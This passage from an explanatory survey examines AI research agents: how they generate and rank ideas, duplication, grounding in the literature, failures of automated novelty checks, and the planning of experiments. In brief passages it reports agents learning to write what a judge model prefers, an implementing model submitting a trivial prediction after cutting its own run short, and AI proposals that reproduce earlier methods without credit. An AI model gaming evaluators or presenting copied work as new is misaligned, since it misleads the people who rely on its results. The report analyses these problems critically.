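A small blind evaluation gives a more independent check. Experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but its lead was narrow, since four equally good systems would each average 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

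Newer systems have adopted the procedure. *CytoCoScientist* (2026), which works on biological questions, removes hypotheses that duplicate another in meaning and compares every remaining pair, allowing draws. It then refines one hypothesis or merges two compatible ones, and includes the results in later rounds.

### Proposals built from parts of earlier papers

A third approach limits what the model can combine. *Scideator* (Radensky, Siangliulue and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that breaks papers into purposes, mechanisms and evaluations, which it calls *facets*. The user supplies some papers, and the tool retrieves analogous ones and extracts their facets. The user picks interesting facets or lets the tool choose, and a language model recombines them into ideas. The user then selects ideas for a novelty check, and if one isn't new, the tool suggests swapping a facet.

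As an invented example, a proposal for the aerial-photograph problem described earlier might combine the purpose "find the photograph that a caption describes" with the mechanism "link each phrase to a region of the image", taken from a paper on medical scans, and the evaluation "mean recall". If someone had already published that combination, the tool might suggest another mechanism and keep the other parts. The user can see where each part came from, which is harder when a model writes the whole idea at once. The user also does most of the selecting, so the tool helps a person explore more than it screens proposals automatically.

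SciAgents uses a *knowledge graph*, a network of concepts linked by their relations. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) reports that the developers built the graph in advance from papers on materials inspired by biology. The system takes a random path through the graph, and four agents (an "ontologist", two "scientists" and a "critic") turn the concepts along the path into a proposal of about 8,100 words. The random path can bring together concepts that a model would not otherwise combine. The system outputs only text, and the graph does not change as research proceeds.

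A missing link between two concepts in SciAgents' graph may mean that nobody has studied the connection, but it may also mean that the software missed a relevant paper, or that someone tried the idea, failed and published nothing. *AutoResearch AI* similarly warns that a poor graph limits the quality of the ideas and may exclude unusual but valuable ones. *AI-Supervisor* is therefore too generous when it credits SciAgents with finding gaps that come from the graph and not from a model's hallucinations.

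The survey credits both systems with stronger scientific grounding but cites no test of whether their structure leads to better proposals. The closest evidence is ResearchAgent's ablation, because its entity table is also a simple record of which concepts go together. Using relevant entities instead of random ones raised scores on a five-point scale by 0.11 points for problems, 0.09 for methods and 0.05 for experiments. These gains are small, and a table of word pairs contains much less information than a graph of named relations.

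### Searching over a tree

Yamada and colleagues describe AI Scientist-v2 as already having its proposal when its tree search begins, and each node in the tree is an experiment that the system runs immediately. Their description does not support the claim in *AutoResearch AI* that the system is the clearest example of an agent that searches over research directions before committing to one.

At each node, Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and the code for it, and the system runs the code for up to an hour. If the code crashes, the system labels the node buggy. If the code runs, a model that can read images checks the plots and may still label the node buggy. The system then extends several nodes in parallel. Sometimes it picks a buggy node to repair, and otherwise it picks the nodes GPT-4o rates most promising based on their measurements, training behaviour and plots. The search has four stages: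 a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. After each stage, a model selects one node as the starting point for the next, and the system drops the other branches.

Larger trees led to papers that received higher scores from an automated reviewer. But a larger tree also contains more experiments, so this does not show that the tree itself helped. A fair test would compare the tree with the same number of experiments run in a simple sequence. The automated reviewer is also lenient, since it accepted 52% of the 2025 conference submissions that the conference had rejected. Because experimental results guide this search, it cannot show whether searching over untested proposals works.

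*EvoScientist* (2026) is a better example of the survey's fourth approach. It searches over a tree of ideas, using criticism as it goes, and then ranks the candidates in an Elo tournament by novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. A Gemini model compared its ideas with those of four other systems, including AI Scientist-v2, and on average preferred EvoScientist's for novelty 82.5% of the time and for feasibility 64.2% of the time. These comparisons don't show how much the tree search contributed, because EvoScientist also differs from the other systems in other ways, such as keeping a memory of past successes and failures. The Gemini judge used the same four criteria as the tournament, which gives EvoScientist an advantage over systems that select for something else.

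### Do agents that share a model really disagree?

All of Co-Scientist's agents run on Gemini 2.0 models, and ResearchAgent's controller and reviewers run on GPT-4. Making one copy of a model the critic changes its instructions but not what it learned in training. If the model wrongly predicts that a method works, the critic will probably make the same error.

For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) ran five generators on five language models and collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. The generators were a single prompt and versions of The AI Scientist, ResearchAgent, Co-Scientist and Agent Laboratory, in which agents with different roles discuss a proposal. Each run started from five related papers. Tang and Yang converted every idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured the distances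 between the embeddings.

| Source of ideas | Average distance between ideas in the same area | Average distance from the starting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| The AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |

(For the last row, the first column uses the human-written starting papers themselves, and the second uses later papers that cite them.)

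Agent Laboratory depends most on discussion between roles. Its ideas moved furthest from the starting papers but were no more varied than those from a single prompt. The discussion, or the literature search that came with it, seems to have pushed the ideas in similar directions. Co-Scientist's tournament and ResearchAgent's staged review both produced more varied ideas than a single prompt, though less varied than those in human papers. ResearchAgent's ideas were the most varied of the systems' even though it has only one controller, which is evidence against the idea that more agents bring more points of view.

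Using several models makes the ideas slightly more varied. Ideas from the same model were about 0.55 apart on average and ideas from different models 0.57, which closes less than half of the gap to human papers. GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model in the study, produced the least varied ideas, at 0.518. Different models may therefore share many tendencies. Four judge models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, all ranked Co-Scientist's outputs first on 15 research goals, but their agreement is weaker evidence if models tend to favour similar outputs, especially since the human experts had only a slight preference for Co-Scientist.

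These distances are limited evidence because language models tend to write in similar styles, and an embedding may register that as similarity between ideas. The study also measured the variety of finished ideas, not whether the critics raised independent objections. A direct test would give critics that share a model and critics on different models the same number of calls, then count the real flaws each group found.

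### How often do the ideas repeat?

The agent in Stanford's 2024 study generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 remained after near-duplicates were removed. The share of duplicates, about 95%, depends on how similar two ideas have to be to count as duplicates. Generating more ideas from the same prompts and papers would probably have added few new ones.

Lu and colleagues also report that The AI Scientist often produced very similar ideas in different runs, and even with different models, though they give no rate. They chose to highlight four of the system's papers on generating two-dimensional shapes, two of which propose networks with a pair of parallel branches.

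Tang and Yang found that 90.4% of the AI ideas used a method that was absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5% asked a new research question. Applying a new method to an existing question can be useful, as the aerial-photograph project shows, but a novelty score that rewards new methods will not show how few of the questions are new. The more elaborate generators were no better at predicting where research would go. Ideas from the single prompt covered 33.1% of the keywords that were most common in each field a year later, and ideas from the other four covered between 23.4% and 32.8%.

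Duplicates are particularly troublesome in a tournament because ten versions of one good idea can fill the top ten places and use up comparisons that could have gone to other ideas. Partly for this reason, Co-Scientist has a separate agent that maps how similar the hypotheses are. The map also helps pair similar hypotheses in matches, so that the tournament can select the best version of each idea.

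### When does a larger search help?

A simple model shows how the value of a search depends on its scores. Suppose that an agent scores $n$ distinct proposals and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that scores and true merit both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $\rho$. The expected merit of the chosen proposal, in standard deviations above the average, is

$$\rho \, m_n$$

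where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 2.5 for 100 proposals and 3.2 for 1,000.

In the Stanford execution trial, the correlation between expected and actual effectiveness among AI ideas was 0.17. At that correlation, choosing the proposal with the highest expected effectiveness from 100 gains about 0.43 standard deviations in actual effectiveness over the average proposal, and choosing from 1,000 gains about 0.55. Doubling the correlation to 0.34 would help more, raising the gain from 100 proposals to 0.85. Duplicates reduce the gain, because 1,000 proposals that contain only 100 distinct ideas offer little more to choose from than 100 proposals. If the true correlation is zero, which the trial could not rule out, generating more proposals would not improve the choice.

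Co-Scientist's scores partly track correctness on questions with known answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct, and taking the top-rated answer to each question gave 78.4% accuracy. Gottweis and colleagues also built a harder test from 200 recent biology papers, in which the system tried to rediscover a published hypothesis without access to the paper. They measured the chance that the reflection agent's reviews scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Feedback from the meta-review agent raised it from 0.521 to 0.597, so even with feedback the reviews ranked a wrong answer above a right one about 40% of the time.

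The formula also assumes that a search does not change how scores relate to merit. An agent that revises its proposals to win comparisons can break this assumption by learning to write what the judge prefers. In a possible example, *EvoScientist* suggests that its tree search and tournament favour ideas that are "more explicit". An explicit proposal is easier to carry out, but describing a method clearly does not make it more likely to work.

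## How is a proposal tied to existing evidence?

A proposal can be explicit and well organised but still be wrong about what earlier research found. Most of the agents described so far search the literature to give the model relevant text, but a reader often cannot tell which paper, if any, supports each claim in the resulting proposal.

An evidence-aware proposal keeps those links for each claim and records the limits of the findings behind it. In the invented aerial-photograph example, the proposal would cite both the study where local features helped on everyday photographs and the study where that gain disappeared among near-identical objects. Readers could then see why the evidence is divided.

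Kong and colleagues note that retrieval reduces fabrication by putting sources in front of the model, but does not ensure that the sources are correct, that their versions are consistent or that the model represents them faithfully.

### Four forms of grounding

*Grounding* is the general term for tying a model's output to sources. *AutoResearch AI* describes it as "evidential state management" and distinguishes four forms by what the agent keeps after reading.

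The simplest way to tie a proposal to evidence is to have the agent write search queries, retrieve and rerank papers, and summarize them. LitLLM, a tool that drafts related-work sections, works this way. The method is fast and covers many papers, but the summary can omit contradictions and qualifications that later stages need. For example, "Local features have given mixed results" may accurately summarize the two studies above, but it gives an agent no reason to report results for crowded scenes separately.

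Other systems, such as OpenScholar and PaperQA2, answer scientific questions with citations to supporting passages, so a reader can check whether a passage supports a claim. But these citations may be lost when the agent moves from answering a question to planning an experiment. A system that looks for supporting passages may also miss opposing ones.

A third form stores structured relations between methods, concepts, datasets and limitations, as in the knowledge graph that SciAgents uses to find ideas. This makes it easier to compare many papers at once, but the structure can be too simple to record the conditions under which a result was found. For example, the link "local features improve retrieval" omits that the result came from one study on everyday photographs.

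The most durable form is a reusable literature memory. The agent fills in a card for each paper with its claim, method, result and limitation, links the cards, and consults them again at later stages. This memory would keep both studies in the example intact. The record of which cards influenced which decision can get lost, though, and an error on a card will reappear every time the agent uses it. The survey's examples of this form are weak because they are end-to-end systems such as The AI Scientist, whose literature search or novelty check is very different from a store of evidence cards.

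### What EviGraph asks a proposal to contain

*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent whose language model must complete a record for every hypothesis it suggests, including the hypothesis's grounding in existing evidence. The main fields are below, with invented entries for the aerial-photograph project.

| Field | What the model must supply | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
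| Gap | A problem that earlier work leaves open | Models confuse aerial scenes with similar layouts |
| Limitation of prior work | What earlier methods fail to do | They match whole images to whole captions |
| References | Identifiers of retrieved papers that show the limitation | Papers 4 and 11 |
| Mechanism | Why the new method should work | Words in the caption pick out the details that distinguish similar scenes |
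| Prediction | A measurable quantity, a condition and a direction | Mean recall on RSICD rises when text selects the features |
| Refuting condition | An observation that would count against the hypothesis | Average recall over five runs does not beat the baseline |

The record also has fields for the general idea, the method and the conditions under which the hypothesis should hold. The instructions forbid the model from inventing citations or describing a predicted outcome as observed.

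This record is much better than a paragraph of free text, but it requires references only for the limitation of prior work, not for the mechanism, which is the reason to expect success. It also has no field for contrary findings, so a model could complete every field and leave out the study in which local features failed. Adding a field for the strongest contrary finding and the searches used to look for one would take very little work.

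EviGraph generates hypotheses, groups them, runs small pilot experiments and tests the most promising group in full. It then builds a graph that connects the problem, gap, hypothesis, experiment, findings and claims. The language model also serves as an inspector that checks each connection. If a hypothesis does not fit its gap, the agent rewrites the hypothesis and everything that depends on it. The graph can keep a negative result from the agent's own experiment, but its permitted links include "supports" and nothing for "contradicts".

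Ren and colleagues trace one run on classifying short texts. The inspector found that the research gap concerned needlessly complicated output layers, whereas the hypothesis concerned patterns in the model's attention. The agent then regenerated the hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim. The catch was useful, but it came after the full experiment. The mismatch was visible from the gap and the hypothesis alone, so the same inspection at the planning stage could have avoided the first run.

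In the main experiments, EviGraph competed with two other research agents, NanoResearch and AutoResearchClaw. All three used the same language model, the same computing environment and the same time limit per experiment. On 25 machine-learning topics, EviGraph's overall score was 86.45 out of 100, against 60.37 for NanoResearch and 59.6 for AutoResearchClaw. Ren and colleagues also measured reliability on these topics and 20 further tasks:

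| System | Claims in the paper that the run's records support | Reported values that match the records |
|---|---|---|
| EviGraph | 37.85% | 87.73% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27% | 53% |
| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.15% |

EviGraph supported more of its claims than the others did, though more than 60% still lacked support. Part of the shortfall may come from the measure, which counts statements about earlier research as claims but accepts only evidence from the agent's own run. For the same reason, the measure cannot show whether a proposal represented the literature correctly.

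The results also don't show which part of EviGraph helped. The pilots or the repeated repairs could account for the whole improvement. Ren and colleagues ran no component ablation, arguing that removing one part would change how the others work. An ablation would be harder to interpret for that reason, but still useful. They could, for example, have removed only the references from the candidate record.

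### Hypotheses that carry their sources

*HypER* (Vasu, Basu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to write medical hypotheses from chains of papers. Each paper in a chain cites the one before it and is supposed to extend its findings. To build the chains, a larger model labelled each later paper as irrelevant to the earlier one, inspired by it or dependent on it. These labels matched expert judgments only about 63% of the time.

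Vasu and colleagues then made faulty chains by inserting unrelated papers, and trained the small model to find the breaks. Given a new chain, HypER assesses the papers, explains how they connect, and proposes a research idea and a specific hypothesis. One chain began with a trial of a self-management programme for chronic disease and continued through studies of community health workers. HypER proposed that teams of nurses and community health workers would produce lasting improvements in blood sugar and reduce diabetes-related emergency visits. A reader who doubts the hypothesis can trace its reasoning back through the papers in the chain.

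Ten medical experts rated hypotheses from 15 chains, and the average scores out of 5 were 4.22 for feasibility, 3.69 for impact and 3.21 for originality. They did not rate hypotheses from the untrained model, so the effect of training on these scores is unknown. The chains also have a gap similar to EviGraph's, because the label "dependent" does not distinguish a study that confirmed the earlier finding from one that overturned it, and the model sees only abstracts, which often omit limitations.

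### How an automated novelty check works

The references in a proposal show what the agent found. A novelty check looks for what it missed. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, describe the check used by the agent in Stanford's 2024 study:

1. A language model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and uses the results to write further queries. It stops after ten rounds or 100 papers.
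2. The model scores the papers for relevance and keeps the ten closest.
3. It compares the proposal with each of the ten and discards the proposal if any of them is substantially the same.

The AI Scientist uses a simpler version, which reads up to ten results per query for up to ten rounds. If it finds no clear match, it labels the idea novel.

To catch a copied method, the check has to find the original paper and then recognise the match:

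$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{found})$$

New wording can make both steps fail. A search based on the proposal's vocabulary may miss a paper that describes the same method in other terms, and the model may treat the two descriptions as different methods even when it has both. The more basic problem is that a failed search gives the same result as a search for an original idea.

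Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested The AI Scientist on reducing the energy use of recommender systems. They gave it two seed ideas they knew were not new, and it generated ten more. It labelled all twelve as novel, including one of its own, micro-batching, which is a well-known way of processing training data in small groups.

Beel and colleagues attribute the errors to a reliance on keyword matching. That explains some of them, but a keyword search should have found the published papers that already used the exact name of one seed idea, "e-fold cross-validation". The system missed those papers, and it still failed to cite them when it later wrote a manuscript on the idea, although Semantic Scholar listed them. The test covers only twelve ideas in one field, and the system had rejected a few ideas in earlier trials, so its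 error rate is uncertain.

### What experts found when they looked for copying

Reviewers in the 2024 Stanford study rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, but nobody had asked them to search for a source. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that a document was plagiarised and to try to find the original.

The experts examined 50 AI-written documents. Thirty-six were new proposals from a slightly reduced version of the Stanford agent, four were proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten were showcased papers from The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the researchers who wrote the suspected sources, and these researchers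 could confirm or lower scores of 4 and 5.

The authors confirmed scores of 5 for seven documents and 4 for another five, a total of 12 out of 50 (24%). Counting cases in which the authors could not be reached raises the figure to 36%. The confirmed cases included two of the four Stanford examples and three of the ten AI Scientist papers.

In one Stanford example, the proposal was to estimate a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An earlier paper, *Generating with Confidence*, had described the same technique using the standard term "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected. Each step of the proposed method corresponded to a step in the paper, and the paper's authors agreed. The proposal had passed both the automated check and human review.

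These results are good evidence of overlap but weaker evidence of copying, because a model may have reproduced a paper from its training data or arrived at a similar method by recombining common parts. The difference hardly matters when deciding whether to spend money on an experiment. A more serious limitation is that the experts did not examine any human proposals. Researchers also reinvent methods, and an expert told to expect plagiarism might judge their proposals harshly too. The study therefore shows that many AI ideas are less new than they look, but it does not show that they are less new than human ideas.

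The confirmed scores also give a rough estimate of how few duplicates the Stanford check catches. Leaving out the showcased documents, 7 of the 36 new proposals, about 19%, had confirmed scores of 4 or 5. The check normally discards about 1% of proposals, so even if all of those are true duplicates, it catches only about one duplicate in twenty. The sample is small, and the experts chose which three of five proposals to read, but the true rate would have to be far below 19% for the check to be reliable.

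### Is the problem finding the paper or recognising it?

Gupta and Pruthi separated the two steps with an easier test. They asked GPT-4o to disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals, and then tested two models as detectors:

| What the detector had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% caught | 89.0% caught |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
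| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

When given the source paper, both models usually recognised the match. If they recognise it equally often after a search, dividing the second row by the first suggests that the search found the source for about 58% of the proposals with Claude and 77% with GPT-4o. OpenScholar and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave each. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the figures don't measure false alarms.

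Finding the paper was the main obstacle here, but these were deliberate copies of single papers. Research agents more often combine several sources or change part of a method, which makes overlap with earlier work a matter of degree. Tests from 2026 suggest that models are poor at judging it even when given the relevant papers.

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the ICLR conference. Each idea came with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, so the models did not have to search. They had to predict the novelty grade, from 1 to 5, that human reviewers had given. None of the seven models correctly identified any idea with the lowest grade, "not novel". GPT-5 and o3 had the smallest average error, 0.93 points. Going by the distribution of grades in the test set, always answering 3 would have given a smaller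 error, 0.86.

GPT-5's explanations were much better than its grades. They covered about 90% of the overlaps with earlier work that the reviewers had mentioned, according to an automated comparison. GPT-5 could often name what was old about an idea and still call the idea fairly new. Newer models did not grade any better. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models on the same benchmark, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The best scored 17.1 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each grade equal weight. GPT-5 had scored 17.2 in the original test, and random guessing would score about 18.

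Models do better when the differences are larger. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked six models to separate highly rated ICLR papers that reviewers had praised as original from poorly rated ones that reviewers had called unoriginal. Claude Opus 4.6 had a macro-F1 score of 80.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 60.7, while guessing would give about 50. But the original papers were also the highly rated ones, so a model could score well by recognising good papers in general.

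The verdicts were also unstable. In some cases, a model changed its choice on more than half of the same pairs when told that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Retrieval did not reliably help. On a set that included AI-written ideas, giving the models five related abstracts changed their scores by between −2.0 and +5.2 points. Two systems built to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt. One of them retrieves and reranks papers before giving its reasons. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* reports a correlation of 0.384 between that system's scores and expert ratings, compared with 0.385 for GPT-5 Mini.

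A match in a novelty check is useful because someone can read the matching paper. Finding no match is weak evidence that an idea is new, so it should not decide which proposals get computing time. Models explain overlaps better than they grade them, so it makes more sense to ask for the closest earlier method and how the proposal differs from it than for a score.

### Does grounding pass on the literature's mistakes?

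A proposal can describe a paper accurately and still repeat its errors. EviGraph's reviewing agent must treat the supplied literature as authoritative and may not use outside knowledge, so if a cited study is wrong, the agent can verify every citation to it and still approve the proposal.

The choice of papers also adds bias. HypER gives citation counts a 30% weight when it chooses papers for its chains, which favours already popular work. Gupta and Pruthi found in informal trials that models asked to add citations tended to name a few well-known papers. Failed experiments are less likely to be published, so even a complete search will make many methods look more reliable than they are.

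No one appears to have published a measurement of how often research agents carry such errors into proposals. Researchers could measure this without much difficulty. They could add papers with known mistakes to an agent's library, along with later papers that correct them, and count how many proposals rely on the mistakes and how many cite the corrections.

The objection is a reason to improve grounding, not to give it up. A model without retrieval has also learned mistakes from the published literature, and its proposals have no references to check. When a journal retracts a paper, a system that links proposals to their sources can find every proposal that depended on it.

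### Does grounding make ideas less novel?

Grounding might also suppress unusual ideas, since an idea with few precedents has few papers to cite. HypER provides the most direct measurement. Vasu and colleagues compared it with the same model before training, using an automatic measure of how well each explanation matched the supplied papers and an automated novelty check modelled on The AI Scientist's:

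| Chain of papers | Match with the papers: before | After | Judged novel: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.305 | 0.327 | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Some papers replaced | 0.303 | 0.364 | 47 of 72 | 44 of 70 |
| Broken by a switch to unrelated work | 0.269 | 0.324 | 20 of 27 | 11 of 26 |

Grounding improved in every row, and the share of hypotheses judged novel fell. The drop was large only for the broken chains, from 74% to 42%. Across all chains, the share fell from 67% to 58%, which could be due to chance.

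The broken chains are also the hardest to interpret. A model that mixes two unrelated lines of research may produce a combination that nobody has published, sometimes because it makes no sense. HypER learned to discard the unrelated papers, so it may have stopped producing nonsense, good unusual ideas or both. The novelty check doesn't distinguish between the two, and the same kind of check labelled micro-batching as new. It may also favour hypotheses that stray from their sources, because a search is less likely to find a match.

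Expert judgments suggest that tying proposals to existing papers can also make them too narrow. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, gave models the background papers behind recent computer-science publications and asked them for new research questions. The study compared these with the questions that the original researchers had pursued. Model judges preferred the generated questions, while experts preferred the researchers' own. The experts found many generated questions narrow or too closely tied to one source, such as a question about a single paper's dataset or metric.

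The human questions came from highly cited published papers, which gave them an advantage. The study also had no comparison group of models working without background papers, so the narrowness may come from the models rather than from grounding. Tang and Yang's finding that AI ideas stay closer to their starting papers than later human papers do has the same limitation, because all of their generators started from papers.

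Other results weakly suggest the opposite. EviGraph had the highest novelty score of the three systems on the 20 further tasks, 5.9 against 5.05 and 4.8, but it differed from the others in many ways besides grounding. ResearchAgent's proposals received higher average ratings when the model had related papers, but those averages covered several qualities besides originality.

So the evidence for a trade-off is thin, and how an agent uses the literature probably matters more than whether it does. If a screen rewards proposals for the number of papers that support them, it will favour safe extensions of popular work. An agent can avoid this by requiring each proposal to state the evidence for and against it, without requiring that evidence to be favourable. A proposal with no precedent could then be labelled speculative and still proceed, perhaps to a small pilot.

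## How is a proposal turned into an experiment that can be run?

A well-sourced idea cannot be tested, even in a small pilot, until someone chooses the measurements, the comparison and the analysis. A feasibility check then determines whether the available people and equipment are enough to carry out the plan.

The claim from the aerial-photograph project, that better local understanding improves retrieval, shows how the two fit together. In this invented version, each decision depends on the one before it, and each can fail for its own reason:

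| Link in the chain | Decision | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | "Local understanding" means using the image details that a caption mentions | Experts may mean something else by it |
| Observable quantity | Mean recall, with crowded scenes reported separately | No labels show which scenes are crowded |
| Comparison | The same model with and without text-guided selection of features | The baseline's code is not public |
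| Data or apparatus | RSICD and one graphics processor | The processor has too little memory |
| Procedure | Train each version five times with the same settings | Ten runs would exceed the budget |
| Analysis | Compare the difference in average recall with the variation between runs | Five runs are too few to detect the expected gain |

Finally, the plan must include enough runs to distinguish a real gain from variation between runs. If recall varies between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of the difference between two averages of $n$ runs is $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With $s = 0.4$ points and five runs of each version, that is 0.25 points, so a gain of half a point would be barely detectable. Halving the standard error would take 20 runs of each version, so the planned analysis partly determines how much compute the experiment needs.

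A full feasibility check covers whether the data, tools, computing power, time, money and skills are available, and whether the experiment is safe and ethical. Some of these checks, such as finding out whether a dataset exists, only require looking something up, so it makes sense to do them first.

Language models differ in how well they design tests. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, had four models write proposals from 200 groups of related papers and compared the proposals in pairs. The better models stood out for their tests and metrics, not for more fluent writing.

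### An air-pollution hypothesis as four simulations

*TianJi-Environ* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that tests hypotheses about air pollution by running experiments in WRF-Chem, a computer model that simulates weather and atmospheric chemistry together.

One hypothesis concerned summer ozone over the North China Plain. Ozone forms in sunlight from other pollutants, including nitrogen oxides, but cutting nitrogen oxides does not always reduce it. The hypothesis was that airborne particles alter the effect of a cut, because they block sunlight and weaken the mixing of air near the ground. The system breaks a hypothesis like this into five parts, each of which determines part of the experiment:

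1. *The starting condition* is hazy, still summer weather, which determines the region and dates. The simulation covered 15–18 June 2021.
2. *The processes to change* are nitrogen oxide emissions and the particles' effect on sunlight. These determine what differs between runs.
3. *The proposed mechanism* runs through sunlight, light-driven reactions and the height of the layer in which air mixes. Each step needs its own measurement.
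4. *The final response* is ozone, measured as the highest eight-hour average of the day.
5. *The decision criteria* specify which outcomes would support the hypothesis, weaken it or leave it unresolved.

The result was four runs, which combine two emission levels with two settings for the particle effect. Their changes in ozone, in parts per billion (ppb) relative to the control run, were:

| | Normal emissions | Nitrogen oxides cut by 30% |
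|---|---|---|
| Particle effect off | 0 (control) | −0.058 |
| Particle effect on | −0.021 | Almost the same as −0.021 |

The hypothesis is about a difference between differences, so no single pair of runs can test it. The agent has to compare the effect of the cut with and without the particle effect:

$$(O_{\text{both}} - O_{\text{particles}}) - (O_{\text{cut}} - O_{\text{control}}) \approx 0 - (-0.058) = 0.058 \text{ ppb}$$

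Taken literally, the result means that the particles cancelled the effect of the cut, but that effect was tiny to begin with. Ozone on a polluted summer day can reach about 100 ppb.

The intermediate measurements fitted the hypothesis better. With the particle effect turned on, sunlight at the ground fell by 2.26% and the height of the mixing layer by 1.25%. But the results included no measurement of the light-driven reactions, a central step in the mechanism. Zhao and colleagues call the hypothesis partially supported, which is generous given such weak evidence for its main claim. The agent could have avoided the omission by checking before the runs that the model would output every quantity in the plan.

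### How BLAZE divides the checks

BLAZE, which Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, assigns different steps of experiment planning to different agents. Its plan synthesiser turns a hypothesis into a structured specification with a method, data, baselines, metrics, ablations and risks. A Methodologist Agent decides what the experiment must measure, compare or manipulate. An Experiment Agent checks that the data, tools and computing environment are available and that the system can log the results. A Statistician Agent chooses tests and measures of uncertainty that suit the planned evidence.

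In one illustrative example, an idea for detecting objects in difficult lighting began with image enhancement that adapts to the light. By the fourth version, it specified baselines, sets of images with different lighting, and measures such as accuracy on small objects and processing time.

BLAZE then scores the hypothesis on novelty, significance, falsifiability, feasibility, readiness of the evidence, and ethical and operational risk. If $s_i$ is the score on dimension $i$ and $t_i$ its threshold, the hypothesis proceeds only when

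$$s_i \geq t_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

A high score on one dimension cannot make up for a low score on another. If the scores were averaged, a plan that scored 9 out of 10 on five dimensions and 1 on feasibility would get 7.7 and might pass, even though nobody could carry it out.

The drawback of six gates is that each one can wrongly fail a good proposal. If each does so one time in ten, and the errors are independent, about 47% of good proposals will fail at least one gate. BLAZE loses fewer of them by sending most failed proposals back for revision. For example, a plan that fails on feasibility can return with a narrower task or a first stage that needs fewer resources.

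Once a plan passes the feasibility check, its data, baselines, metrics, analysis, budget and stopping conditions are fixed. An agent may repair broken code but may not silently change the dataset or the metric to get a result. Without this rule, debugging could turn the approved plan into a different experiment.

Yao and colleagues say that their case studies do not establish general improvements in reliability, efficiency or quality. The checks currently apply only to computational work. The system's fields for laboratory safety limits and physical permissions are for future use.

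### When safety or ethics rules out a plan

BLAZE's gate for ethical and operational risk lists four possible responses, which are adding safeguards, restricting the scope, requiring human approval and ending the project. No other BLAZE gate lists ending the project as a response. Ethical and operational constraints override the scientific case for an experiment when the two conflict.

This is a sensible exception. More money or time can often solve an ordinary feasibility problem, and a weak but harmless plan wastes only the resources used to run it. A dangerous experiment can injure people or release something harmful, and the agent cannot undo that by learning from the result. A reviewer should refuse a plan to analyse private medical records without permission, even if it is cheap, well designed and likely to give a clear answer. The agent might still be able to test the hypothesis with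 records that patients have agreed to share.

### Does the written idea determine the experiment?

If a plan leaves important decisions open, two people who follow it may run different experiments. Researchers can test for this by giving the same plan to two implementers. Two studies from 2026 did so with language models and got very different results, partly because they measured different things.

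In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) mainly studied forecasting, but they also had Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.1 write ideas for improving or worsening solutions to three small machine-learning tasks. Each model then implemented its own ideas and the other's. For 58 of the 66 ideas, the two implementations scored within 0.25σ of each other, where σ is the standard deviation of the score changes on a given task. Of those 58 pairs, 25 had exactly the same score.

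Some of the exceptions were open-ended ideas, such as those that let the implementer choose which additional data to use, so the two models in effect ran different experiments. In other cases, one implementation failed. For example, a model might set its own time limit, stop before training had finished and submit a trivial prediction. A clearer description would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

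The high agreement probably doesn't extend to ordinary research proposals, because the instructions required each idea to be a single change that another engineer could make from the description alone, with specific models, features and settings. One idea from the main dataset named the line of code to edit and the number to change, from 0.3 to 0.03. Many ideas in that dataset also changed the score by less than 0.25σ. If the same was true in the swap, some pairs may have agreed only because neither version changed the score much.

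*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* tested larger changes to the training of language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 ideas for each of two tasks, and an idea counted as completed if its run produced a valid, non-zero result. When GPT-5 rather than Sonnet implemented the ideas, the completion rate fell from 84% to 42% on the task of training a model to solve mathematics problems, and from 90% to 78% on the task of training a small language model more efficiently.

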